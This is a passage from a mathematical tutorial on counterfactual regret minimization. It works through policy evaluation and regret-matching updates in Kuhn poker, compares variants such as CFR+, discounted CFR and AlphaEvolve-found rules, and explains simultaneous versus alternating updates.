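The totals for Q and Qpb are complete only after the walk also visits the deal where player 2 holds the jack. That deal adds 1/8 and 1/4 at Q, bringing the totals to the −1/12 and 1/6 in the earlier table. At Qpb it adds −1/12 and 1/6, bringing the totals to −1/6 and 0.

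For this reason the program should not change any policy until the walk is over. If it updated Qpb right after the deal with the king, it would evaluate the deal with the jack under a different policy. The program in Neller and Lanctot's tutorial updates regrets during the walk, but it deals one random pair of cards per walk, so in Kuhn poker it visits each information state at most once.

After all six deals, player 2's values are as follows. Player 2 acts only once in a hand, so η_2 is always 1 and the trajectory q-values equal the counterfactual values.

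| State | η_-2(s) | q-value: pass; bet | Counterfactual value: pass; bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jp | 1/6 | −1; −1/2 | −1/6; −1/12 |
| Qp | 1/6 | 0; 1/2 | 0; 1/12 |
| Kp | 1/6 | 1; 3/2 | 1/6; 1/4 |
| Jb | 1/6 | −1; −2 | −1/6; −1/3 |
| Qb | 1/6 | −1; 0 | −1/6; 0 |
| Kb | 1/6 | −1; 2 | −1/6; 1/3 |

To check these results, we can add up a player's counterfactual values vᶜ(s) over the states where that player makes a first decision. The sum must equal the player's expected payoff in the whole game. Player 1's values are −7/24 at J, 1/24 at Q and 9/24 at K, which add up to 1/8. The values at player 2's six states add up to −1/8.

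Programming the walk from the pseudocode of Srinivasan and colleagues requires a correction to step 4. The listing computes η_-i at every history but adds the payoff to the total without multiplying by it. The error does no harm in the first round of Kuhn poker, where all the histories in a state have the same weight, but it matters once the opponent's play depends on their card. At Qpb against player 2's equilibrium policy, calling would score 2 − 2 = 0 and folding −1 − 1 = −2, so player 1 would always call with the queen, as if a bet revealed nothing about player 2's card. The derivation in the same paper and the pseudocode in the tutorial both apply the weight correctly.

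### One single-agent problem for each player

The same values can also be computed by looking at one player at a time. Lecture notes from MIT set out player 1's side of Kuhn poker as a tree of six decisions: J, Q and K, each followed by a possible second decision after a pass and a bet. The program first attaches to each of player 1's actions the payoffs from hands that end before player 1 acts again, weighted by η_-1. It then works up from the last decisions with the rule

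qᶜ(s, a) = (weighted payoffs of hands that end before player i's next decision) + Σ_{s′} vᶜ(s′)

where the sum runs over player i's possible next information states after action a. When player 1 passes with the jack and player 2 passes too, the weighted payoff is 2 × 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6. The only possible next state is Jpb, where the average of −1/6 and −1/3 is −1/4. The total is −1/6 − 1/4 = −5/12, which agrees with the direct calculation.

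This is the Bellman equation for q_π with one change. The single-agent version multiplies each next state's value by the probability of arriving there. Counterfactual values already contain that probability, so the program adds them directly. With q-values, the same step for the jack is 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × (−3/2) = −5/4, where the second 1/2 is η_-1(Jpb)/η_-1(J) = (1/6)/(1/3).

CFR therefore performs exact policy evaluation for two single-agent problems at once. Passing values from Jpb back to J is valid because neither policy changes during the evaluation, but the values hold only for the current round.

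### Why the player's own reach is left out

In the first evaluation, exactly one action at each of the 12 information states is better than the state's current value, so regret matching, the update rule, gives that action probability 1. Player 1 now bets with every card at the first move. At the second decision, player 1 would fold the jack and call with the queen and king. Player 2 bets after every pass, and answers a bet by folding the jack and calling with the queen and king.

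Under these policies play never reaches player 1's second decision, because player 1 never passes. Yet its counterfactual values are not zero. Player 2 would bet after any pass, so η_-1 is 1/3 at each of these states, twice what it was before:

| State | η_1(s) | η_-1(s) | Counterfactual value: pass; bet | Trajectory q-value: pass; bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3; −2/3 | −1/3; −2/3 |
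| Q | 1 | 1/3 | 0; −1/6 | 0; −1/6 |
| K | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3; 1/2 | 2/3; 1/2 |
| Jpb | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3; −2/3 | 0; 0 |
| Qpb | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3; 0 | 0; 0 |
| Kpb | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3; 2/3 | 0; 0 |

Passing is now better than betting with every card, and this depends on what player 1 would do next. With the king, passing is worth 2/3 because player 1 would call at Kpb. If player 1 still folded there half the time, passing would be worth only 1/6, and betting would look better.

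If CFR also weighted its values by player 1's own reach, every value at the second decision would be 0, and player 1 would learn nothing there until it started passing again, however much player 2 changed in the meantime. Under CFR's actual weighting, if player 2 stopped bluffing and bet only kings, the counterfactual value at Qpb would be −1/6 for folding and −1/3 for calling. The advantage would switch to folding even though player 1 never reached Qpb. In the king example, single-agent policy iteration also needed values at decisions its current policy did not reach.

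Counterfactual values also leave out the player's own reach because the player controls it. If it were included, the regrets at Jpb would shrink whenever the player chose to bet at J, regardless of how well they played at Jpb. Zinkevich and colleagues stress that a player can minimise the counterfactual regret at an information state by controlling only the choice made there, which allows CFR to update each state separately. D'Amico-Wong and colleagues describe counterfactual regret as an upper bound, because it measures how much the player could regret an action after changing earlier moves to reach s as often as possible.

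The opponent's reach has the opposite effect. Because player 1 always bets, η_-2 is 0 at Jp, Qp and Kp. All of player 2's counterfactual values there are therefore 0, and this round adds nothing to the regrets. The q-values are undefined because they are conditional on an event of probability zero. As long as player 1 never passes, player 2's choices at these states can't affect the result of the game. Player 2's strategy is still to bet after every pass, and it doesn't change until player 1 passes again and the values become informative.

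### What a full sweep costs

The program keeps three tables, each with one entry for every action at every information state: the counterfactual value being summed in the current round, the cumulative regret, and the running total that produces the average policy. In Kuhn poker, each table has 24 entries. At each history, the walk adds η_i(s) π(s, a) to the running total. Each information state in Kuhn poker has two histories, so each entry gets this amount twice, but the factor of two cancels when the program turns the totals into probabilities. The program stores nothing permanently for individual histories, although the walk visits all 55 of them, including the root and 30 terminal histories.

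Memory therefore grows with the number of information states and time with the number of histories, and poker has far more histories than information states. Zinkevich and colleagues counted about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. They grouped similar hands to get a smaller game with 1.65 × 10¹² game states and 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets, or nearly 29,000 game states per information set.

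Each iteration on this game followed one random sequence of cards instead of making a full sweep. It covered 18,496 game states, and one processor core completed about 750 iterations a second. At that speed, about 14 million game states a second, a full sweep would have taken about 33 hours.

According to D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, CFR needs up to the order of Aᴰ updates per sweep in a game with A actions at each decision and a depth of D moves, whereas a method that learns from one playthrough at a time needs at most the order of D. Some of CFR's work is wasted. In their example, half of the game is poker and the other half is an identical copy where every payoff is 0. CFR explores the zero-payoff half completely in every iteration, although occasional playthroughs would be enough there.

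Two measures speed up full sweeps without changing the results. First, the program can skip any part of the tree where both players' running probabilities are 0, because every amount it would add there is 0. Neller and Lanctot leave this shortcut as a question for their readers. Second, the program can process histories at the same depth in parallel, because their values do not depend on one another. Kim (2024) rewrote the sweep as operations on dense and sparse matrices for a graphics processor. This implementation ran up to about 401 times as fast as the Python version in the OpenSpiel library and, on a larger set of games, up to about 204 times as fast as the C++ version. The speedup grew with the size of the game, but the implementation used more memory.

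## Policy improvement: regret matching

After each evaluation, CFR uses regret matching to turn the counterfactual values into the next policy. Single-agent policy iteration would take a greedy step here.

### The rule

The counterfactual regret of action a at information state s in round t is

r_t(s, a) = qᶜ_t(s, a) − vᶜ_t(s)

where the subscript t marks values under the policies of round t. A positive regret means that always choosing a at s would have earned more than the player's mixture of actions there. Because vᶜ_t(s) is the average of the counterfactual values under π_t, the regrets average to zero under that policy:

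Σ_a π_t(s, a) r_t(s, a) = 0

The cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds so far, R_T(s, a) = r_1(s, a) + … + r_T(s, a). Let R⁺ stand for its positive part, which equals R when R is positive and 0 otherwise. Regret matching sets

π_{T+1}(s, a) = R⁺_T(s, a) / Σ_b R⁺_T(s, b)

and plays uniformly if no action has a positive total. Zinkevich and colleagues write the rule with average regrets, but dividing every total by T leaves the proportions as they were. Doubling all the payoffs also changes nothing, and the rule has no step size to tune.

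Regret matching uses the uniform fallback at a state only until some action there has a positive total regret. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, prove that some action always has a positive total after that. The policy then plays only actions with positive totals, and their regrets on each iteration average to zero under the policy, so at least one of them has a regret of zero or more and its total stays positive.

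In the first round of Kuhn poker, player 1's values with a jack are −5/12 for passing and −1/6 for betting, which average −7/24. The regrets are therefore −1/8 for passing and +1/8 for betting. They are the same with a queen or a king because, against a uniform opponent, both actions on average put the same amount at stake in showdowns. Betting does better because player 2 sometimes folds to a bet and player 1 sometimes folds after passing. Only betting has a positive total regret, so player 1 bets every card in round 2.

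### The second and third updates in Kuhn poker

In the second evaluation, the opponent bets after every pass and calls with the queen and king, and passing has a higher value than betting for every card. Player 1 bet with probability 1, so the value of the state equals the value of betting, and the regret for betting is 0.

| Card | Value: pass; bet | Regret: pass; bet | Cumulative regret: pass; bet | Probability of betting in round 3 |
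|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1/3; −2/3 | 1/3; 0 | 5/24; 3/24 | 3/8 |
| Q | 0; −1/6 | 1/6; 0 | 1/24; 3/24 | 3/4 |
| K | 2/3; 1/2 | 1/6; 0 | 1/24; 3/24 | 3/4 |

The policies stay the same at the other nine information states. Player 2 learned nothing at Jp, Qp and Kp because player 1 never passed.

In round 3, a greedy step on the latest values would make player 1 pass with every card, while a greedy step on the cumulative regrets would make player 1 pass with the jack and always bet with the queen and king. Regret matching mixes the two actions with probabilities that depend on the size of the cumulative regrets. Passing with the jack gained twice as much in round 2 as passing with the queen or king, so the probability of betting falls more for the jack.

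In round 3 player 2's policy stays the same, so player 1's values at the first move do too. Only the regrets change, because player 1 now mixes. With the jack, the regrets are +1/8 for passing and −5/24 for betting. This brings the totals to 1/3 and −1/12, so player 1 stops betting the jack. With the queen and the king, the totals become 1/6 for passing and 1/12 for betting, so player 1 bets them one time in three.

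Player 2 can learn at Jp again because player 1 now passes a quarter of the time with a queen or a king. Player 1 calls a bet with either card, so bluffing is worth −1/6 and passing −1/12. A greedy player 2 would stop bluffing at once. With regret matching, the regret of +1/12 for passing raises its total regret from −1/24 to +1/24, equal to the total for betting, so player 2 bluffs half the time in round 4.

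### What the memory of past rounds does

The regret totals cover all rounds, so when an opponent changes policy, the player's policy shifts only as far as the new regrets outweigh the earlier ones. In a game with one decision per player, the totals measure how well each action would have done against the opponent's average policy.

Cumulative regrets also keep the effects of old mistakes. Player 1 stopped folding the king at Kpb in round 2, but the total still includes betting's regret of 1/8 from round 1, which arose partly because of that folding. This is why player 1 still bets the king three times out of four in round 3.

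Remembering past values is not enough, because a greedy player, who always picks the action with the highest total, can do badly. Suppose a state has two actions, a and b. In round 1, a is worth 1/2 and b is worth 0. After that, b is worth 1 and a is worth 0 in even rounds, while a is worth 1 and b is worth 0 in odd rounds. From round 2 on, the action with the higher total is always the one about to earn 0. After 1,000 rounds the greedy player has earned at most 1/2, while playing b throughout would have earned 500. Regret matching moves towards playing each action half the time, and its largest cumulative regret after 1,000 rounds is only about 16. Neller and Lanctot note informally that a player who always picks the most regretted action is predictable and therefore exploitable.

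In a game with one decision per player, acting greedily on cumulative regret is equivalent to fictitious play, which converges when the game is zero-sum. In a larger game, the values at an information state also change with the player's own later decisions, as they did for the king between rounds 1 and 2. CFR therefore uses a rule whose guarantee holds for any sequence of values.

### The bound on cumulative regret

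Let Δ be the payoff range, the highest payoff minus the lowest, which is 4 in Kuhn poker, and let |A| be the number of actions at s. After T rounds of regret matching, every action satisfies

R_T(s, a) ≤ Δ√(|A|T)

The average regret per round is then at most Δ√(|A|/T), which goes to zero as T grows. The proof tracks the sum of the squared positive total regrets from one round to the next.

1. Adding a regret to a negative total gives less than adding it to 0. So R⁺_t(s, a) is never larger than the absolute value of R⁺_{t−1}(s, a) + r_t(s, a), and

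 Σ_a R⁺_t(s, a)² ≤ Σ_a [R⁺_{t−1}(s, a) + r_t(s, a)]²

2. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

 Σ_a R⁺_{t−1}(s, a)² + 2 Σ_a R⁺_{t−1}(s, a) r_t(s, a) + Σ_a r_t(s, a)²

3. The middle term is zero. Regret matching makes R⁺_{t−1}(s, a) equal to π_t(s, a) times the sum of the positive totals, and the regrets average to zero under π_t. If there are no positive totals, the term is zero anyway.

4. No regret is larger than Δ in absolute value, so the last term is at most |A|Δ².

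The sum of squares therefore starts at 0 and grows by at most |A|Δ² per round. After T rounds it is at most |A|Δ²T, so no single total can exceed Δ√(|A|T).

Geometrically, step 3 means that the vector of positive totals is at right angles to the vector of new regrets, where each vector has one coordinate per action. In the third round at J, in units of 1/24, the totals before the round were (5, 3) and the new regrets were (3, −5), so their dot product is 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the new totals (8, −2) is the sum of the two squared lengths, 34 + 34 = 68, which matches 8² + (−2)². A walk whose every step is at right angles to its current position gets only about √T steps away from the start after T steps.

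The regret matching proof makes no assumption about where the values come from, so the opponent may change in any way, whereas the policy improvement theorem needs a fixed environment. The proof bounds the total regret over all rounds but does not guarantee that the newest policy is better than the last. A separate theorem by Burch and colleagues shows that an update never does worse against the opponent policy it was computed from. The total regrets at each of a player's states together bound the player's overall regret.

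The bound is a very pessimistic forecast. After three rounds of Kuhn poker, it allows a cumulative regret of 4√6, or about 9.8, at J, where the largest cumulative regret is actually 1/3. Part of the gap arises because the bound uses the full payoff range, although the factor η_-i(s) limits the regrets at J to a third of that range. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, by Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, reports a test of CFR on a version of matching pennies with a payoff range of 6. The average policies came within 0.001 of equilibrium, measured as each player's average loss to a best response, after 3,539 rounds. The bound guarantees this accuracy only after 72 million rounds.

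### Where the rule comes from

Tammelin and colleagues credit both the rule and its bound to David Blackwell, who in 1956 studied repeated decisions with several payoffs at once. The decision-maker receives a list of payoffs each round and wants the average list to approach a given set, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell's procedure finds the point of the set nearest to the current average, then chooses a mixture of actions that cannot, in expectation, push the average further out in the direction from that point to the average.

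For regrets, the list has one entry per action, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry. Replacing every positive entry with 0 gives the nearest point in the target, so the direction from that point to the current list is the list of positive parts. Mixing actions in proportion to those parts makes the next regrets perpendicular to this direction.

The name "regret matching" comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), which proposed a rule in which a player either repeats their last action, j, or switches to another action, k. The probability of switching to k is proportional to how much more the player would have earned if they had played k every time they played j. A fixed constant keeps the probability of repeating j above zero.

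CFR's rule has no such inertia, because it compares each action with the value of the whole policy, regardless of which action came last. Hart and Mas-Colell's result also differs from CFR's. If all players follow Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play that a referee could recommend without giving anyone a reason to disobey. Both rules give some probability to every action with positive regret. Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with fictitious play and other methods that choose only the best action.

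### Hedge and truncated regrets

CFR can use any rule at its information states that keeps average regret going to zero. The main alternative to regret matching is Hedge, which makes probabilities proportional to exponentials of the totals:

π_{T+1}(s, a) ∝ exp(R_T(s, a)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the policy favours the leading action. D'Amico-Wong and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every exponent leaves the policy unchanged, so a program can store cumulative counterfactual values instead of regrets. With a well-chosen temperature, Hedge's bound grows with the square root of ln |A| instead of |A|, which matters when there are many actions. But the right temperature depends on the size of the payoffs and the number of rounds. Hedge also never gives an action probability 0, so the tree walk cannot skip any branches.

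Boltzmann Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, also uses a softmax, but over average q-values. If one action is better by 0.01 in every round, its average lead stays at 0.01, while its cumulative lead reaches 10 after 1,000 rounds. At a fixed temperature, only a softmax over cumulative values eventually plays that action almost all the time.

CFR+ keeps regret matching's proportions but changes the totals. After every round it resets negative totals to zero:

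Q_t(s, a) = max(Q_{t−1}(s, a) + r_t(s, a), 0)

Tammelin and colleagues prove the same bound of Δ√(|A|T) for this rule, by nearly the same steps, but the rule adapts faster when the best action changes. Suppose action a is better than b by 1 for 1,000 rounds, and b is better by 1 after that. Under regret matching, b's total regret is −999.5 when the change happens, so the player keeps playing a for another 1,000 rounds, until that total is positive. With truncation, b's total is 0 when the change happens, and b gets probability 2/3 after one round.

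The truncated rule's regret against the best sequence of actions with at most k − 1 changes is at most k times the usual bound, whereas regret matching's regret against such a sequence can grow in proportion to T even when k is 2.

In practice, CFR+ converges much faster than CFR. On the matching pennies game, CFR+ needed 343 rounds to reach the accuracy that took CFR 3,539. On random games with 1,000 actions a side, it reached an exploitability of 0.0001 in 331 rounds, and CFR did not reach that level in 10,000. CFR+ also alternates updates and gives later policies more weight, so these figures do not measure the effect of truncation alone. But in Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game, adding only truncation to CFR also sped up convergence. Tammelin and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, running it on 4,800 processors for 68 days.

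### Discounted regrets

Truncation removes negative totals but keeps old positive ones in full. Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, shrinks both. After round t it multiplies positive totals by tᵅ/(tᵅ + 1) and negative ones by tᵝ/(tᵝ + 1). Setting α = β = 1 gives linear CFR, which weights round t in proportion to t. Brown and Sandholm recommended α = 1.5 and β = 0, which shrinks positive totals slowly and halves negative ones every round.

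Discounting helps linear CFR because of how regrets behave in actual games, where the early rounds are the least informative. The worst-case guarantee does not explain the advantage. *Solving imperfect-information games via exponential counterfactual regret minimization* (Li, Wang et al., 2020) quotes a bound for regret matching with weights w_t on the rounds, under which the weighted average regret is at most Δ√|A| × √(Σ w_t²)/Σ w_t. This is the usual Δ√(|A|/T) for equal weights and about 15% larger for weights proportional to t.

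### Rules found by AlphaEvolve

Because designing these rules takes so much trial and error, researchers at Google DeepMind automated it. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) repeatedly rewrites a program and an evolutionary search keeps the variants that score well. The search started from CFR+ and could change the code for how regrets accumulate, how the totals become a policy, and how the policies enter the average. The score was the exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games.

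The winning program, VAD-CFR, adjusts its discounts to how much the regrets fluctuate, along with several other devices. The researchers removed its parts one at a time and kept three in a simpler version, WOP-CFR. In round t it updates the totals by

R_t(s, a) = d × R_{t−1}(s, a) + r_t(s, a)

where d is t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) for a positive old total and t^−0.1/(t^−0.1 + 1) for a negative one. The next policy is proportional to

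max(0, d × R_t(s, a) + r_t(s, a)/(1 + t/100))^1.5

The second term counts the latest regret again, to predict that the next one will be similar. The exponent shifts more probability to the leading action. The average policy leaves out the first 500 rounds and weights the later ones by t².

Under the paper's formula, the multiplier on negative totals falls from 1/2 in the first round to about 1/3 in the thousandth, which is not far from the constant 1/2 of discounted CFR. The paper describes this discount as falling rapidly towards zero, but it is the negative totals that do so, because the multiplier applies again in every round.

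The researchers compared both programs with seven earlier methods on 18 games, including the four used in the search. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 games and WOP-CFR on 14, and both ranked in the top three on every game. WOP-CFR's exploitability was typically about 24% lower than VAD-CFR's on the test games, but about six times higher on the four training games. This suggests that the search fitted VAD-CFR's extra devices to the training games.

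Removing the 500-round delay from VAD-CFR typically made exploitability on the test games about 100 times higher. Removing the uneven discounts made it about 12 times higher, and removing the prediction and the exponent about 8 times. The delay, which affects the average policy, was therefore the most valuable discovery, but its length may have been fitted to the length of the runs, since 500 is half of the 1,000 rounds in every run.

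The results come from a single run of the search, on games with fewer than 350,000 information states. WOP-CFR also has no proof of convergence. Its policy is not proportional to the positive totals, so it loses the right angle that limits the growth of regret in regret matching.

The table shows how much the rules differ when applied to the first two evaluations above. Each row gives player 1's resulting probability of betting in round 3 of Kuhn poker.

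| Rule | J | Q | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy on the latest values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WOP-CFR | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Regret matching with truncation | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Hedge with τ = 1/8 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Regret matching | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Greedy on cumulative regret | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row is only an illustration for Hedge, which would have bet with probability 0.88 in round 2 instead of 1, so its second evaluation would have been slightly different.

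### The same change for a single agent

Some versions of policy iteration for one agent also replace the greedy step with a rule that uses past value estimates as well as the current one. In *POLITEX* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2019), the agent runs its current policy for a phase of fixed length and estimates the q-values from the resulting data. The next policy is a softmax over the sum of all the estimates so far, which amounts to running Hedge at every state. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call the method "softened and averaged policy iteration".

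A single agent with exact values does not need this, because greedy steps already reach the optimum. When values are estimated, however, one bad estimate can make a greedy agent abandon a good action completely, whereas it has little effect on a sum over many phases. In problems with a discount factor γ, the loss from estimation errors can grow with 1/(1 − γ)² under greedy policy iteration, but only with 1/(1 − γ) under the softened version. At γ = 0.99 these factors are 10,000 and 100.

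For tasks that never end, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a regret bound of order T^(3/4) + ε₀T after T time steps, where ε₀ is the error that remains in the estimates however long each phase lasts. The bound does not depend on the number of states. When neural networks represent the q-values, storing their sum requires keeping every past network. Training a single network on a buffer of data from all the past policies, so that it approximates the average of their q-values, takes less memory.

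## In what sense each update improves the policy

A CFR update improves a player's policy against the opponent policy the player has just evaluated. Burch and colleagues prove this for both CFR and CFR+. The player gets this gain only if the opponent's policy stays the same, but under simultaneous updates it usually changes in the same round.

### The step at one information state

After evaluating an information state s in round t, regret matching turns the new cumulative regrets into the policy π_{t+1}. Burch and colleagues show that this policy scores at least as well as the old one on the values that the player has just computed:

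Σ_a π_{t+1}(s, a) qᶜ_t(s, a) ≥ Σ_a π_t(s, a) qᶜ_t(s, a)

The right-hand side is vᶜ_t(s). The left-hand side is what the state would be worth if the player switched to the new policy at s and kept the old one everywhere else.

Their proof replaces the old totals with the new ones, one action at a time, and shows that the value never drops below vᶜ_t(s). *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a shorter derivation for the truncated totals of CFR+, and the same algebra applies to ordinary regret matching.

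1. The gain from switching at s equals the average regret under the new policy, Σ_a π_{t+1}(s, a) r_t(s, a).

2. The new policy is proportional to the new positive totals R⁺_t. The proof of the regret bound showed that Σ_a R⁺_{t−1}(s, a) r_t(s, a) = 0, and subtracting this zero gives

 gain = Σ_a [R⁺_t(s, a) − R⁺_{t−1}(s, a)] r_t(s, a) / Σ_a R⁺_t(s, a)

3. No term in the numerator is negative. A positive regret cannot lower an action's positive total, and a negative regret cannot raise it.

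If no action has a positive total before the update, the sum in step 2 is still zero. If no action has a positive total after the update, the policy is uniform both before and after it, so the gain is zero.

The second update at J in Kuhn poker is an example. The positive total for passing rises from 0 to 5/24, the total for betting stays at 3/24, and the regrets are 1/3 for passing and 0 for betting. The formula gives a gain of (5/24 × 1/3)/(8/24) = 5/24. Computing the values directly gives the same gain, since the old policy of always betting was worth −16/24 and the new policy of betting with probability 3/8 is worth −11/24. A greedy step would switch to always passing and gain 8/24.

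The sum of the positive totals is in the denominator, so the same change in the totals brings a smaller gain once they have grown. The steps in regret matching therefore get smaller over time.

Under ordinary regret matching, the gain can also be zero when a better action exists. In the earlier example where b overtakes a after 1,000 rounds, the policy does not change for the next 999 rounds, although a greedy step would gain 1 immediately. Under CFR+, the gain is strictly positive whenever a better action exists, because totals are never negative and so an action with a positive regret always ends the round with a larger total.

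### From one state to the whole policy

The result for one state assumes that the player keeps the old policy everywhere else, but CFR updates the policy at all of a player's states in the same round. For example, the value of passing at J depends on what player 1 does at Jpb, and the policy there may have changed as well.

Burch and colleagues show that, against the same opponent policy, the update's changes at later states never lower the counterfactual value of any action at any of the player's information states. The proof works backwards from the last decisions, using the same rule that builds an action's value from those of the player's next states.

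1. At a last decision, the player has no later moves. The value of each action depends only on chance and the opponent, so the update leaves it unchanged.

2. At an earlier decision, assume that the claim already holds at every next state s′. Then the value of s′ under the new policy satisfies

 Σ_b π_{t+1}(s′, b) qᶜ_new(s′, b) ≥ Σ_b π_{t+1}(s′, b) qᶜ_t(s′, b) ≥ Σ_b π_t(s′, b) qᶜ_t(s′, b)

 where qᶜ_new is the value when the player follows the new policy from then on. The first inequality is the assumption, and the second is the result for one state.

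3. The value of every next state has therefore risen or stayed the same, and the payoffs of the hands that end earlier have not changed. So the claim also holds at the earlier decision, and the argument can move up another level.

The player's payoff in the whole game is the sum of the values at the player's first decisions. Writing u_i for player i's expected payoff, the result is

u_i(π_{i,t+1}, π_{-i,t}) ≥ u_i(π_{i,t}, π_{-i,t})

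The comparison works because η_-i does not depend on player i's policy, so the old and new values carry the same weights.

With the king, a change later in the game makes an earlier action better. Against the uniform opponent, passing at K had a counterfactual value of 1/4 and betting had 1/2, so player 1 switched to always betting. In the same update, player 1 stopped folding at Kpb, which raised the value of passing to 1/2. The switch to betting was therefore no longer necessary, but it did no harm because betting was still worth 1/2.

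A program can also use the improved value immediately. *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) describes a variant that updates later states first and passes the value of their new policy up the tree. With this change, passing and betting at K would have equal value for player 1. The variant did slightly better in experiments on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with 936 information states, but the thesis's convergence proofs do not cover it.

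### The same theorem as for one agent

Regret matching meets the condition of the classical policy improvement theorem, that taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one is at least as good as following the old one throughout. Dividing the inequality for one information state by η_-i(s) turns the counterfactual values into q-values and gives the classical condition for policies that randomise. The division is impossible where η_-i(s) is zero, but play cannot reach such a state against this opponent, so the state does not affect the payoff.

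With the opponent's policy fixed, the rest of the argument is the classical proof in the opposite order. That proof uses the new policy for the first move, then for the first two, and so on, returning to the old policy afterward. Burch and colleagues switch to the new policy at the last decisions first and work backward.

CFR against a fixed opponent is policy iteration with smaller steps. The guarantee would hold in every round, so the player's payoff would never fall. The average overall regret goes to zero, so the average payoff would approach that of a best response. The latest payoff would be at least as high as the average, so the current policy would approach a best response too.

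### When both players switch at once

The first update in Kuhn poker shows what happens when the opponent's policy does change. The table gives player 1's expected payoff for each combination of the old uniform policies and the new ones.

| | Player 2 stays uniform | Player 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays uniform | 1/8 | −5/12 |
| Player 1 switches | 1/2 | −1/3 |

Each new policy is a best response to the uniform opponent, worth 1/2 to player 1 and 5/12 to player 2. But when both players switch, player 1 gets −1/3, less than before the update.

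Most of player 1's loss comes from betting the jack. That bet was worth −1/2 when player 2 folded half the time. After the update, player 2 folds only the jack, which player 1 is holding, so the bet always loses 2. Player 2 also gets 1/3, less than the 5/12 expected from the update.

The predicted gains from the updates add up to 11/12, but in a zero-sum game the players' actual gains must add up to zero. Whenever the predicted gains have a positive sum, at least one player gains less than predicted.

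Exploitability is no more reliable as a measure of progress. It falls from 11/12 to 2/3 in this first round, since a best response to either new policy earns 1/3, but it rose in weighted rock-paper-scissors.

The second update turns out differently because player 2's policy does not change. Player 1 starts passing with some hands, and the payoff rises from −1/3 to −1/24, as the theorem guarantees. A best response would have earned 1/3, so player 1 gets just under half of the possible gain.

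### Updating one player at a time

Under alternating updates, player 1 evaluates and updates against player 2's current policy, and player 2 then evaluates and updates against player 1's new policy. Because the other player's policy is fixed during each update, every gain the theorem guarantees is a gain in the actual game.

The next table shows two alternating rounds of updates in Kuhn poker, starting from the uniform policy and again using ordinary regret matching. Each row gives the payoffs after the update.

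| Who updates | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (uniform start) | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Player 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Player 2 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 1 | −1/12 | 1/12 |
| Player 2 | −1/8 | 1/8 |

Player 2's first update is now computed against a player 1 who bets every card. After it, player 2 folds the jack and calls with the queen and king, but keeps the uniform policy after a pass because player 1 never passes. Under simultaneous updates, player 2 had already switched to betting after every pass.

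Each update raises the payoff of the player who makes it, and the opponent's next update reverses some or all of that gain. The payoffs move around the game's value, −1/18, without approaching it steadily. Improving a policy against the current opponent therefore does not by itself bring it closer to equilibrium, even when the players update in turn.

Alternation has practical advantages. Burch explains that it makes it easier to compute policies from the regrets when the program needs them, instead of storing them, and to skip the parts of the tree that the opponent never reaches. It also speeds up convergence. In Leduc hold'em, Burch fitted a power of the number of rounds to the exploitability of the average policy, using the last 90% of each run:

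| Algorithm | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | −0.52 | −0.66 |
| CFR+ | −0.60 | −1.52 |

Ten times as many rounds reduce exploitability by a factor of about 33 with an exponent of −1.52, but by a factor of about 4 with an exponent of −0.60. Without alternation, CFR+ loses almost all of its advantage over CFR in this game.

### The gap in the proof for CFR+

Alternation also invalidated the original convergence proof of CFR+. Tammelin and colleagues relied on a theorem that if both players have low average regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium, but that theorem assumes simultaneous updates. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) gives an example in which it fails under alternation.

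Burch and colleagues restate the example as a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If both pick 1, player 2 pays player 1 one unit. Otherwise, nobody pays. Player 2 should always pick 0. Suppose instead that both players alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and that player 1 updates first.

- The regret of player 1 compares player 1's picks with player 2's picks in the same round. Player 1 wins 1 in every second round, and no fixed choice would win more, so player 1's regret is zero.
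- The regret of player 2 uses player 1's next pick, which is always the opposite of player 2's current one. By this measure player 2 never loses anything, so player 2's regret is also zero.

The average policies pick each number half the time. Against player 2's average, player 1 can earn 1/2 by always picking 1, while player 2 can avoid any loss by always picking 0. Exploitability is therefore 1/2 no matter how many rounds the players complete.

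The reason is that the two regrets refer to different pairs of policies. Each player's average regret is the payoff of a best response to the opponent's average policy, minus the average payoff that the player received. Adding both players' regrets gives the exploitability of the average policies, minus the sum of the average payoffs. With simultaneous updates both payoffs come from the same pair of policies, so in a zero-sum game they cancel. With alternation, player 1's payoff comes from the pair (π_{1,t}, π_{2,t}) and player 2's from (π_{1,t+1}, π_{2,t}), and a difference remains:

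exploitability = ρ₁ + ρ₂ − (1/T) Σ_t [u_1(π_{1,t+1}, π_{2,t}) − u_1(π_{1,t}, π_{2,t})]

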